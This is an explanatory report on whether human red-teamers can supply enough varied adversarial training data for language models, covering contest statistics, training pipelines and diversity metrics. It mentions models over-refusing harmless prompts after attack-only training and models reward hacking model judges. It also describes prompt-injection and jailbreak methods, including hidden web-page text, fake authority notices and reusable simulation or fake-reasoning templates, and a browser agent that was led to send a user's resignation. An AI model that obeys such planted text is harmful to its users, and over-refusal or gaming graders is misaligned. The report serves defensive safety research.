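# Limits of human red-teaming as a source of diverse adversarial training data

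## Red-teaming as a source of training data

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail in order to find or fix its weaknesses. AI researchers borrowed the idea from the military and cybersecurity (*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, 2026). Most AI red-teaming now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of these models can also act as agents, which means they use tools to search the web, read a mailbox or run code for the user.

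An attack is an input written to make a model misbehave. The attacker is the person or model that writes it, and the defender is the model it targets. AI companies collect attacks partly to learn where a model is weak before they release it. They also use attacks for adversarial training, in which they reward or demonstrate the safe response so that similar attacks fail in future. People have been a main source of these training attacks. OpenAI stated in *GPT‑Red*, an announcement of 15 July 2026, that people cannot supply enough attacks, or varied enough ones, for this purpose.

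### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack by the user that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. In real jailbreaks, users seek things like malware or advice on biological weapons. As a harmless example, a developer might train a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the model refuses. The reader then asks for a short scene in which two librarians quarrel over the book, and in the scene the model writes, one of them names the murderer. The reader's goal hasn't changed, but the fictional setting has got the model to reveal the ending.

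A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions it should not obey. These instructions can come from several sources, because a model receives standing instructions from the company that runs the application, messages from the user, and web pages, emails and files from tools. Developers train models to rank these sources. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool. The model should follow an instruction from a lower source only if it is compatible with all instructions from higher ones.

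In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack. Suppose a bakery's ordering assistant has instructions never to give a discount above 10%, and a customer sends it a fake notice from head office that lifts the limit for the day. The attack has worked if the assistant then sells bread at half price. In an indirect prompt injection, the attack is in content that the model reads for the user, who is usually the victim. Suppose somebody asks an assistant to summarise a scone recipe, and the site's owner has added white text on a white background telling AI systems to recommend a certain brand of jam. The summary then includes an advertisement, and the user doesn't know why.

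An attack can do more harm when the model can act. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The US standards body NIST (2025) attributes many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Anyone who can put text into the data can therefore try to pass it off as an instruction.

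Papers differ on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classes jailbreaks as one type of direct prompt injection, while *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a separate class. Separating them is useful for training because the right response differs. A model should refuse a jailbreak, or give only the safe part of the help. With a prompt injection like the one in the scone recipe, it should ignore the planted line and write the summary.

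### From a successful attack to a training example

Suppose a red-teamer at the assistant's developer discovers the jam attack. The red-teamer first has to record the standing instructions, the user's request, the page containing the planted line, and the model's response. Recording the planted line alone is not enough, because the same line might fail on another page or after a different request.

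Then a person or a program has to judge whether the attack succeeded. In this example that is easy, because a few lines of code can search the summary for the brand name. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar check for attacks that try to steal private data. It returns 1 if the model's output contains the exact tool call that would send the data to the attacker, and 0 otherwise.

Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because harm is a matter of degree. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, had three classifier models vote on each response. They also ran every attack 64 times, since a model's responses vary between runs. Of 5,000 attacks from a public collection, 2,607 never succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Another 2,388 succeeded in some runs, and 5 succeeded in all of them. More than half of the collection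 therefore exposed no failure that this model could be trained on. The number of attacks in a dataset can be a poor guide to how many are useful for training a given model.

After judging, there are two main routes into training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair the attack with a safe response and adjust the model to make that response more probable. If x is the prompt and y₁ … yₙ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the safe response, training minimises

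−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the prompt and the response so far. For the jam attack, the safe response is simply a good summary of the scone recipe.

A person can write that response, but Shi and colleagues automated the step. They reran successful attacks with a warning added to the prompt and kept only the responses in which the attack failed and the model still carried out the user's request. Gupta and colleagues picked a safe response from the model's own 64 attempts, so they had to drop the five attacks that succeeded every time.

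The other route is reinforcement learning, which does not require a written response to each attack. The model responds to an attack several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the dataset that Guo and colleagues built, each task consists of a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for the attack and a short grading program. They left out jailbreaks because no simple program can grade them objectively, and using a model as the judge invites reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without behaving well. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also uses reinforcement learning against prompt injections. It places them in simulated web content and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply.

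Wallace and colleagues reward the defender for both resisting the attack and completing its original task. If the grader only checked that the brand of jam was absent, a model that declined to summarise anything would get full marks.

Finally, the developer tests the model again with attacks kept out of training, because repeating an attack the model has just trained on proves little. Shi and colleagues also used different tools, conversations and private data in training and testing. For example, they trained the model on attacks on the email tool and kept attacks on the calendar tool for the test. They then replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded on 92% of the prompts with Gemini 2.0 and 18% with Gemini 2.5, which had gone through the training.

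That was a large improvement against old attacks. But Shi and colleagues also reran their automated attack searches to adapt the attacks to the new model. In the calendar scenario, the best attack from one of these searches still succeeded in 94.6% of test cases, compared with 100% against Gemini 2.0. They concluded that if they had only replayed old attacks, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

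Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on their dataset, then tested it against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks as they went. The model followed its higher-priority instructions in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before training.

### Why developers mix in benign examples

A model trained only on attacks tends to over-refuse, meaning that it refuses harmless prompts that resemble attacks. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, training on attacks alone cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 11.5% to between 2% and 3% on the larger of two Llama models, and from 20.1% to about 1% on the smaller. But refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing, rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of such harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful response, the refusal rate fell to 30–72%, still above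 the original range, and the attack success rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*: harmful requests contain plenty of harmless wording, and training ties all of it to refusal. They had another model remove only the harmful part of harmful training requests, so that a request about burgling a filing cabinet became one about opening it lawfully. Their Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before training and all of them after training on harmful examples alone.

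Which benign examples developers add seems to matter more than how many. The same model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with about 22,000 general instructions, but only 1% when trained with 248 benign examples derived from the harmful ones. With the matched examples, however, it also complied with more harmful requests on one test, 8% compared with 1.4% with the general instructions. Guo and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning by adding tasks that look forbidden but are not. In one, the instructions contain a password and state that it is not confidential, and refusing counts as a failure.

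### Finding a weakness and training it away

One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. If the jam line works once, the developer knows that text on a web page can steer the assistant, and a second success adds little. A few findings can therefore be very valuable, even though they would make a tiny training set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes in the product, some to fixes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to focused training of its classifiers, the separate models that watch for misuse. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) likewise presents work with outside experts as a way to inform evaluation and risk assessment.

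Training requires more varied data. If the developer trains the assistant on fifty copies of the jam attack and the attack stops working, the assistant may have learned to ignore instructions on web pages, as intended. It may instead have learned to ignore white text, or never to mention jam. All three lessons fit the examples equally well, but only the first will help when the next attacker hides a line about bank transfers in a calendar invitation. To distinguish the intended lesson from the other two, the training set needs attacks with different goals, locations and wording, along with genuine recipes that call for jam.

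Developers worry that models will learn patterns specific to the attacks they are trained on. Guo and colleagues warn of shortcuts such as refusing whenever a password appears, and they varied their tasks to make such shortcuts fail. Wallace and colleagues write that existing attack sets, whether from human red-teamers, prompted models or real incidents, are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. To avoid this overfitting, Shi and colleagues generated many thousands of successful attacks and placed them in a wide range of conversations.

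Adversarial training data needs to be both large and diverse. A thousand rewordings of the jam line would make a large set with very little diversity, while ten attacks that differed in goal, strategy and scenario would be diverse but perhaps too few to change the model's behaviour reliably.

### OpenAI's claim and its premises

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that human red-teaming exercises produce valuable examples of successful attacks but "cannot generate the volume and diversity of adversarial data" that training needs. It said this was because the exercises take a long time to design and run. OpenAI was introducing its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, so it was also arguing for its own method. It did not state how many attacks people had produced or how many would be enough.

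The claim about diversity is a shift from an earlier OpenAI post on red-teaming with people and AI. There, OpenAI credited people with helping to find diverse issues and attacks, and presented automation mainly as a way to generate more of them. Both statements could be true if people find enough variety to inform a risk assessment but too little to train a model, though that would need to be shown.

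The claim, together with the case for automation that OpenAI built on it, rests on five premises:

1. Adversarial training needs many attacks. If a few dozen well-chosen ones were enough, a small team could write them.
2. The attacks must be diverse. Otherwise a developer could take a handful of human attacks and reword them by the thousand.
3. People cannot supply the number. This is a question of speed and cost, and the answer may depend on who the people are.
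4. People cannot supply the diversity. A large crowd could be very productive and still send in the same few tricks.
5. Automated attackers can supply both.

If training needs large numbers of attacks and people can't write enough of them, human red-teaming is inadequate as the only source of data, however inventive the red-teamers are. It is also inadequate if training needs diverse attacks and people don't produce enough variety. Neither shortage would mean that machines do better. Wallace and colleagues make that further claim, arguing that trained attackers can provide data at the scale, diversity and quality that robustness training requires.

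OpenAI plans to continue human red-teaming alongside GPT-Red, and the same announcement calls it "a critical part of our safety work". Wallace and colleagues add that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider. Writing about the release of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic made the stronger claim that human security researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks.

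## How many successful attacks people produce, and at what cost

Organisers of public competitions, unlike OpenAI, publish how many attacks people produce. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. OpenAI later used a copy of the arena to compare people with GPT-Red. The counts from the original contest are enough to estimate what a large set of human attacks would cost.

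### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or home automation, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario began in the middle of a task. In one, a user had asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant filled in a blank in a marketing email in the inbox. The participant had to get the agent to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

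The assistant's reply also had to give the user no hint of the attack. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. An attack had to pass both checks.

This made the contest harder than one that asks only for a harmful action. In other ways it was easier than attacking a real product. Participants saw the whole conversation, knew which action they had to trigger, and could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters around their models.

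The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Attempts per success

Across all models, participants needed about 31 attempts for each success. They needed about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5.

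Suppose a developer wants k successful attacks in each of s scenarios, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The expected number of attempts is then

ks / p.

For 100 attacks in each of 40 scenarios, ks is 4,000. This is a modest target beside the many thousands that Shi and colleagues generated. At the arena's success rates, it would take the following numbers of attempts:

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Attempts per success | Attempts for 4,000 successes |
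|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 | 800,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 | 400,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 | 308,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 | 83,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 | 47,000 |

The 800,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 would be about three times the number made in the whole competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against that model, which at a 0.5% success rate is roughly 60 successes.

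Even 800,000 attempts is probably too low, because the calculation treats every scenario as equally easy. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Suppose a developer wants the same number of successful attacks from each of 40 scenarios, and attempts succeed 0.9% of the time in 20 of them and 0.1% of the time in the other 20. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but the easier half would take about 222,000 attempts and the harder half 2 million.

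Prize money came to about $4.60 per success. That excludes the staff who built and ran the contest, the judging, the cost of running the models, and the time of everybody who won nothing. Prizes alone don't look like the obstacle, though. The organisers paid about 15 cents per attempt, so 800,000 attempts would cost about $118,000 in prizes, or $29 per success. A company that trains frontier models can afford that, if it can find enough people to make the attempts.

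### How few people did most of the work

The 50 most active participants made about 88% of attempts and had about the same share of successes. They produced around 7,600 successful attacks, or about 150 each. The other 414 people produced around 1,000, or two or three each. Recruiting another 414 people like these would have added only about 12% more successful attacks, while recruiting another 50 like the most active participants would have nearly doubled the total.

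Dziemian and colleagues attribute this partly to skill, writing that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Persistence must also explain much of it. Since the heaviest contributors made about 88% of the attempts as well, their success rate per attempt was close to everybody else's. (They may have chosen harder models, which would hide a difference in skill.)

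Skill is easier to see in the reusable attacks. The researchers searched the successful attacks for near-identical texts that worked in at least three scenarios and found five groups. In each of four groups, a single person wrote all the attacks. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all built on a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With minimal changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. The other three single-person templates used an official-looking protocol, a formatted list of priority rules, and an invented set of ethical modes. The attacks in the fifth group, which began with harmless content such as a job application, came from nine people.

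A good template can raise the number of successful attacks across a whole contest. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time participants discovered widely effective templates. Organisers can get more attempts by raising the prizes or advertising more, but they can't count on newcomers to invent a template like the simulation one. Organisers also seem to regard strong red-teamers as hard to find. After an earlier, larger competition, Gray Swan gave the ten best participants fast-tracked job interviews with itself and the UK AI Security Institute.

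The attempts also used fairly few strategies. A language model labelled the strategies in each attack, and the researchers grouped the labels into about 1,000 clusters, then reduced these to 27 strategies with another model and by hand. The average attempt combined four of them. About half of all attempts claimed a legitimate reason for the harmful action, and more than 100,000 impersonated someone with authority. Only about 1,550 switched languages, and about 1,150 used emotional manipulation.

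The figure of 27 depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the strategies, so it doesn't mean that the participants had only 27 ideas. Success rates varied fairly little between strategies, from 1.6% for emotional manipulation to 4.3% for fake reasoning, in which the attacker inserts text that looks like the model's own thoughts.

### Minutes per attack, before and after training

The number of attempts is only a rough measure of effort, since an attempt may take anywhere from seconds to an afternoon. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured the time directly in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their experiment predates ChatGPT.

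Researchers trained a classifier to recognise when the next sentence of a story introduced an injury. Contractors then tried to write sentences that introduced injuries the classifier would miss. Some had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers added the contractors' attacks to the training data and measured how long it took to beat the new classifier.

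| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool cut the time to find a successful attack by more than a third, and contractors said the work was much more frustrating without it. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time both with and without the tool. The 44-minute estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67 minutes), but even the lower end is well above the original 20 minutes.

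At these speeds, 4,000 attacks on the trained classifier would take about 1,700 hours with the tool and 2,900 without it. Twenty full-time contractors could finish in two to four weeks. The classifier was small and the task was simple, so these times don't help much in predicting the cost of attacking a current model. The doubling is more relevant, because when adversarial training works, the next batch of human attacks costs more, and a developer that trains in repeated rounds pays the higher price each time.

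The attacks also became less useful. Against the better-trained classifiers, contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as a story that only implied a death. When the researchers used the same tool, they wrote attacks with more blatant injuries, partly because they searched in different ways. Hiring more contractors would not necessarily have produced those attacks.

### Checking the attacks

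Ziegler and colleagues also had to pay people to check what the contractors wrote. Contractors were supposed to submit a passage only if they believed it contained an injury, but labellers found one in only 46% of the 1,492 passages that contractors wrote without the tool for the training set, and in 62% of the 4,904 that they wrote with it. A developer that counts submissions can therefore greatly overestimate its supply of successful attacks.

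For the final tests, two people labelled every passage, and a third settled disagreements. The first two disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Successful attacks are often borderline between acceptable and unacceptable, so they need more checking than ordinary data.

Automated judges like the arena's have since made this cheaper for prompt injections, though less so for jailbreaks.

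### Preparation and stale data

Before anyone writes an attack, the developer has to prepare the exercise. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* lists the main steps: choosing the red-teamers, deciding which versions of the model they will use, and providing interfaces, instructions and a format for recording results. Afterwards, staff have to turn the findings into evaluations.

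The arena's organisers had to write a user task, an injection point, a harmful action and success criteria for every scenario. They copied real software repositories for the coding scenarios and built small websites for the computer-use ones. The amount of work is largely fixed, because the same scenarios can serve 100 attempts or 100,000. The burden is greatest for small exercises and for developers that keep needing new scenarios.

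OpenAI's staff warn that red-teaming results from an early version of a model may be obsolete once the developer improves the model or adds safeguards. Testing a nearly finished version gives more representative results but leaves less time to train on them.

The arena results give some indication of how quickly attacks stop working on newer models. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against all the models in the contest and against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in it. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because 344 of the attacks were selected for having succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If all 344 worked again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded about 37% of the time against that model. Roughly five out of six of the attacks would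 have exposed no failure to a developer training Gemini 3 Pro.

The organisers therefore plan to update the benchmark every quarter with new competitions, but models can change faster than that. OpenAI says that over about six months it used successive versions of its automated attacker to train each of its production models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6.

### The strain on red-teamers

Some red-teaming also takes a psychological toll. To test whether a model will produce racist propaganda or descriptions of child abuse, a person has to ask for them convincingly and then read the model's response.

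*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. Participants described poorer sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant alertness to danger, and moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own values. One red-teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn their writing style. The study found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about what they had made it produce.

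Only nine of the people surveyed did any red-teaming, so the survey can't show how common these problems are among red-teamers. Across the whole group, average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more hours of exposure tended to sleep worse, but this correlation doesn't establish that exposure was the cause.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming can harm people in ways that moderation does not, because red-teamers play the abuser and help create the material. Much of its evidence comes from other settings, such as a virtual-reality experiment in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The paper also notes that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their work, so severe distress is not inevitable.

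The main consequence for the supply of attacks is a limit on working hours. Red-teamers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues spent a median of 15 hours a week with such content, while most of the full group spent 30 to 40. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red-teamers with content moderators and reports that most major platforms now limit how much of the worst material moderators see. If AI developers set similar limits, each red-teamer will produce fewer attacks, and developers will need to hire more people. Some red-teamers find it easier to run prompts from a prepared list because they didn't have to think of them, but while this protects them, they are no longer writing new attacks.

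This limit applies mainly to violent, sexual and hateful content. People who try to make an assistant open a garage door, as in one of the arena's scenarios, are unlikely to need the same protection. Strain therefore helps explain why certain kinds of jailbreak are scarce, but it explains little about prompt injection, GPT-Red's main target.

### Evidence that people can supply large numbers

The number of successful attacks in the arena rose roughly in a straight line as attempts accumulated, for every model including Claude Opus 4.5. Participants therefore did not seem to be running out of successful attacks. This suggests that a longer contest would have produced more of them, at about the same number of attempts per success.

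The straight line is weaker evidence about the supply of new ideas, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates aimed at the same model and scenario. A participant could therefore add to the count by changing one word of a successful attack or using it in another scenario. Some of the growth came from participants reusing the templates in this way.

Successful attacks can also be useful to more than one developer. The replayed set included 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and these worked between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. An attack that took 200 attempts to find represents less effort per developer if a dozen developers can use it. The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download, but gave the full set only to the UK and US government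 institutes. Wider sharing would let more developers use each attack, but it would also give more people access to working attacks.

Attacks found on other models are least useful to developers of robust models. Only 2.5% of all the replayed attacks worked against Claude Opus 4.5, including none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models. The developer of the most robust model therefore has to find most of its attacks itself, although a developer with a weak model can reuse thousands found elsewhere.

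Larger competitions have produced far more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 succeeded, or about 2,000 a day. Automated systems judged the attacks quickly, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants could attack the agent directly in conversation or through planted content, and they succeeded against every model in every scenario.

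That is about 29 attempts per success, close to the arena's 31, and the $171,800 prize pool comes to about $2.80 per success. Zou and colleagues report a higher success rate, 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions instead of attempts. They also found that attacks on robust models transferred well to weaker ones. When they tested a selection of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, both models failed in most scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks can therefore remain useful after a new model arrives, although the later result with Gemini 3 Pro shows that developers can't rely on this.

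The researchers applied a stricter judge and then selected up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave them 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 for 22 models and 44 scenarios, so in spring 2025 people could find at least a handful of good attacks for almost every combination. In the later arena, which also required concealment, people found no successful attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios.

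Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 370,724 submissions for a prize pool of $10,000, or less than 3 cents of prize money each. The public dataset, described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), contains 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants. Both figures include failed attempts, which account for most of the cost of human attacks.

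The general claim that people can't supply enough attacks is too strong. One month-long contest produced more than 62,000 successful attacks, and its 1.8 million attempts were more than twice the 800,000 in the calculation for Claude Opus 4.5. But those attempts were spread over 22 models, an average of about 82,000 each. To make 800,000 attempts against one model, a developer would need about 44% of the contest's total effort, equivalent to nearly 900 participants attacking only that model for a month. The developer would also have to repeat much of this work whenever a new model made the old attacks fail.

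## What diversity of attacks means and how it is measured

A collection of 62,000 successful attacks might contain only a few dozen distinct ideas. To judge whether human red-teamers supply enough variety, researchers have to decide what should vary and how to measure it. They have made different choices, and the same set of attacks can look diverse on one measure and repetitive on another.

### Six senses of diversity

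Two attacks can differ in wording, meaning, goal, strategy, scenario, or effect on different models. The table gives a pair of attacks for each kind of difference, based on the earlier examples of the jam advertisement and the bakery's assistant.

| Sense | Two attacks that differ in it | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Two hidden lines that recommend the same jam in different words | Meaning, goal, strategy and scenario |
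| Meaning | A hidden line that tells the assistant to recommend the jam and not the honey, and the same line with "jam" and "honey" swapped | Every word, though in a different order |
| Goal | Two fake notices from head office, one announcing a discount and one announcing free delivery | Strategy and scenario |
| Strategy | A fake notice and a hard-luck story, both aimed at getting half-price bread | Goal and scenario |
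| Scenario | The same hidden line on a recipe page and in a calendar invitation | Wording, meaning, goal and strategy |
| Effect on different models | Two fake notices, one of which works only on model A and the other only on model B | Goal, strategy and scenario |

A program can compare the wording and meaning of attacks directly from their texts, but someone must first define categories before attacks can be compared by goal, strategy and scenario. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes each prompt injection by its consequence, method and environment, which correspond to goal, strategy and scenario. It counts each combination of the three as one vulnerability, however many attacks exploit it.

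When their automated attacker only refined weaknesses it had already identified, 45.5% of its tests succeeded, but they covered just 24 combinations. When it only looked for new weaknesses, 40.0% succeeded and they covered 81. A comparison based only on success rates would therefore favor the first version, which found less than a third as many vulnerabilities.

To measure how attacks affect different models, a developer has to run every attack on several of them. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of published jailbreak methods on 20 models. Mousetrap, which hides a harmful request in layers of logic, succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 and none to Claude Haiku 4.5. MML, which splits an encrypted request between text and an image, succeeded on 4.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 and 75% to Claude Haiku 4.5. The developer of Claude Haiku 4.5 could have collected thousands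 of Mousetrap attacks, however varied their goals and wording, without finding a failure to train on.

Attacks that break the same models may exploit the same weakness, even when they look unrelated. This overlap is only a hint, however, because a weak model may fail against different attacks for different reasons.

### Comparing the texts

The most common diversity score in automated red-teaming compares words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the words or short phrases in one text also appear in another. Self-BLEU applies this to every attack in a set and takes the average:

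self-BLEU = (1/n) Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, the other attacks),

where n is the number of attacks and xᵢ is the i-th attack. A high value means that the attacks repeat each other's words.

Papers report self-BLEU in opposite directions. *VERA-V* (2025) gives self-BLEU values of about 0.44 for its attacks, where lower means more diverse. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports 1 − self-BLEU, where higher means more diverse. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a column headed "Self-BLEU" in which higher also means more diverse. A reader who relies on the label alone could easily rank the attackers in reverse order.

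*PersonaTeaming* uses a count of single words as its main diversity score, to match earlier work on automated red-teaming. By this measure, the jam-and-honey pair in the table has no diversity, although the two lines promote different products. Two recommendations of the same jam can score as very diverse if they share few words.

Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. A program called an encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Treated as arrows, two embeddings have a cosine distance of 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The mean pairwise cosine distance is the average over all pairs of attacks:

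d̄ = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th attack and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs.

Attacks can vary widely in wording but very little in meaning. Zhao and colleagues tested a language model that they simply prompted for attacks, and CRT, an attacker trained in earlier work. The prompted model's successful attacks scored 0.533 for variety of wording, close to CRT's 0.570. But their mean cosine distance, which measures variety of meaning, was only 0.018, compared with 0.360 for CRT.

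The encoder also determines what counts as similar. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that measures which had tracked topic variety stopped doing so when computed with an encoder trained on writing style.

An encoder may also place two attacks with the same strategy far apart because their goals differ, for example when one copy of a template is used to request a payment and another to request a password. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, therefore replaced the goal in each prompt injection, along with any names, addresses and account numbers, with placeholders before computing the embeddings. They also instructed their main encoder to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic.

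### Counting categories

Another approach is to sort the attacks into groups and count the groups. One way is to link every two attacks whose distance is below some threshold t. The number of clusters is then

C(t) = the number of groups with no links between them.

The number of clusters depends heavily on the threshold t. A low threshold puts paraphrases in separate clusters, while a high one merges unrelated strategies. Friedman and Dieng (2022) raise this objection in *The Vendi Score* to measures that need a threshold or a bin size. The arena's figure of 27 strategies depended partly on such a choice.

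Coverage avoids the threshold by starting from a fixed list:

coverage = categories with at least one successful attack / categories on the list.

Damianakis and Psounis use PIAtlas, a list of prompt injection strategies with 6 classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Every entry describes how the attacker constructs the text, so moving an attack from an email to a web page, or changing its goal, does not increase coverage.

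To decide which techniques each successful attack contained, Damianakis and Psounis gave its text to Claude Opus 5.5 three times, without revealing who wrote it, and accepted a label if at least two of the three runs agreed. They didn't rely on the technique the attacker had intended, which can differ from what the text contains. AutoPI, their automated attacker, goes through the list of techniques and prompts a language model for an attack of each kind, but only 78% of its successful attacks contained the requested technique.

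Coverage counts a strategy once, whether it appears in one attack or a thousand. Entropy also takes account of how evenly the attacks are spread. If pₖ is the share of successful attacks that use strategy k, the entropy is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

Dividing the entropy H by ln K, where K is the number of strategies on the list, gives a score from 0 (every attack uses the same strategy) to 1 (all strategies are equally common). Suppose the list has five strategies and two red-teamers each produce 100 successful attacks. The first uses each strategy 20 times, while the second uses one strategy 96 times and the other four once each. Both have 100% coverage, but the first scores 1.0 for entropy and the second 0.14.

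Raising e to the power H converts the entropy into an effective number of strategies. This number is 5 for the first red-teamer and 1.25 for the second, which seems a fair description of someone who relied on one method and tried four others once each.

He and colleagues ran their attacker with four language models and calculated the entropy of its strategies and goals separately. Strategy scores were almost the same, from 0.765 to 0.794, while goal scores ranged from 0.593 to 0.903. A developer who measured only strategies would have judged the four versions of the attacker equally diverse and missed that one kept causing the same few kinds of harm.

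### The effective number of attacks

Entropy treats any two strategies as completely different and any two attacks with the same strategy as identical. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score allows for degrees of similarity. It starts with a table K, in which the entry Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of attacks i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. If λ₁ … λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, then

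Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The eigenvalues add up to 1 and replace the shares pₖ in the entropy formula. Roughly, each one is the weight of an independent way the attacks vary. The result is again an effective number, so a set with a Vendi score of 4 is as diverse as four attacks with nothing in common.

A set of eight attacks might consist of four pairs of duplicates, with nothing shared between pairs. Of the 28 possible pairs, four are duplicates at distance 0 and the other 24 are at distance 1, so the mean distance is 24/28 = 0.86. The Vendi score is exp(ln 4) = 4, because four eigenvalues are 1/4 and the other four are 0.

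If we replace one attack in each pair so that all eight are completely distinct, the mean distance rises to 1.0. All eight eigenvalues are now 1/8, so the Vendi score is 8. The number of different attacks and the Vendi score have both doubled, but the mean distance has increased by only 17%.

The problem gets worse as sets become more varied. If a large set is split evenly among m unrelated strategies, two randomly chosen attacks use different strategies with probability about 1 − 1/m. Going from 10 strategies to 20 therefore raises the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.95.

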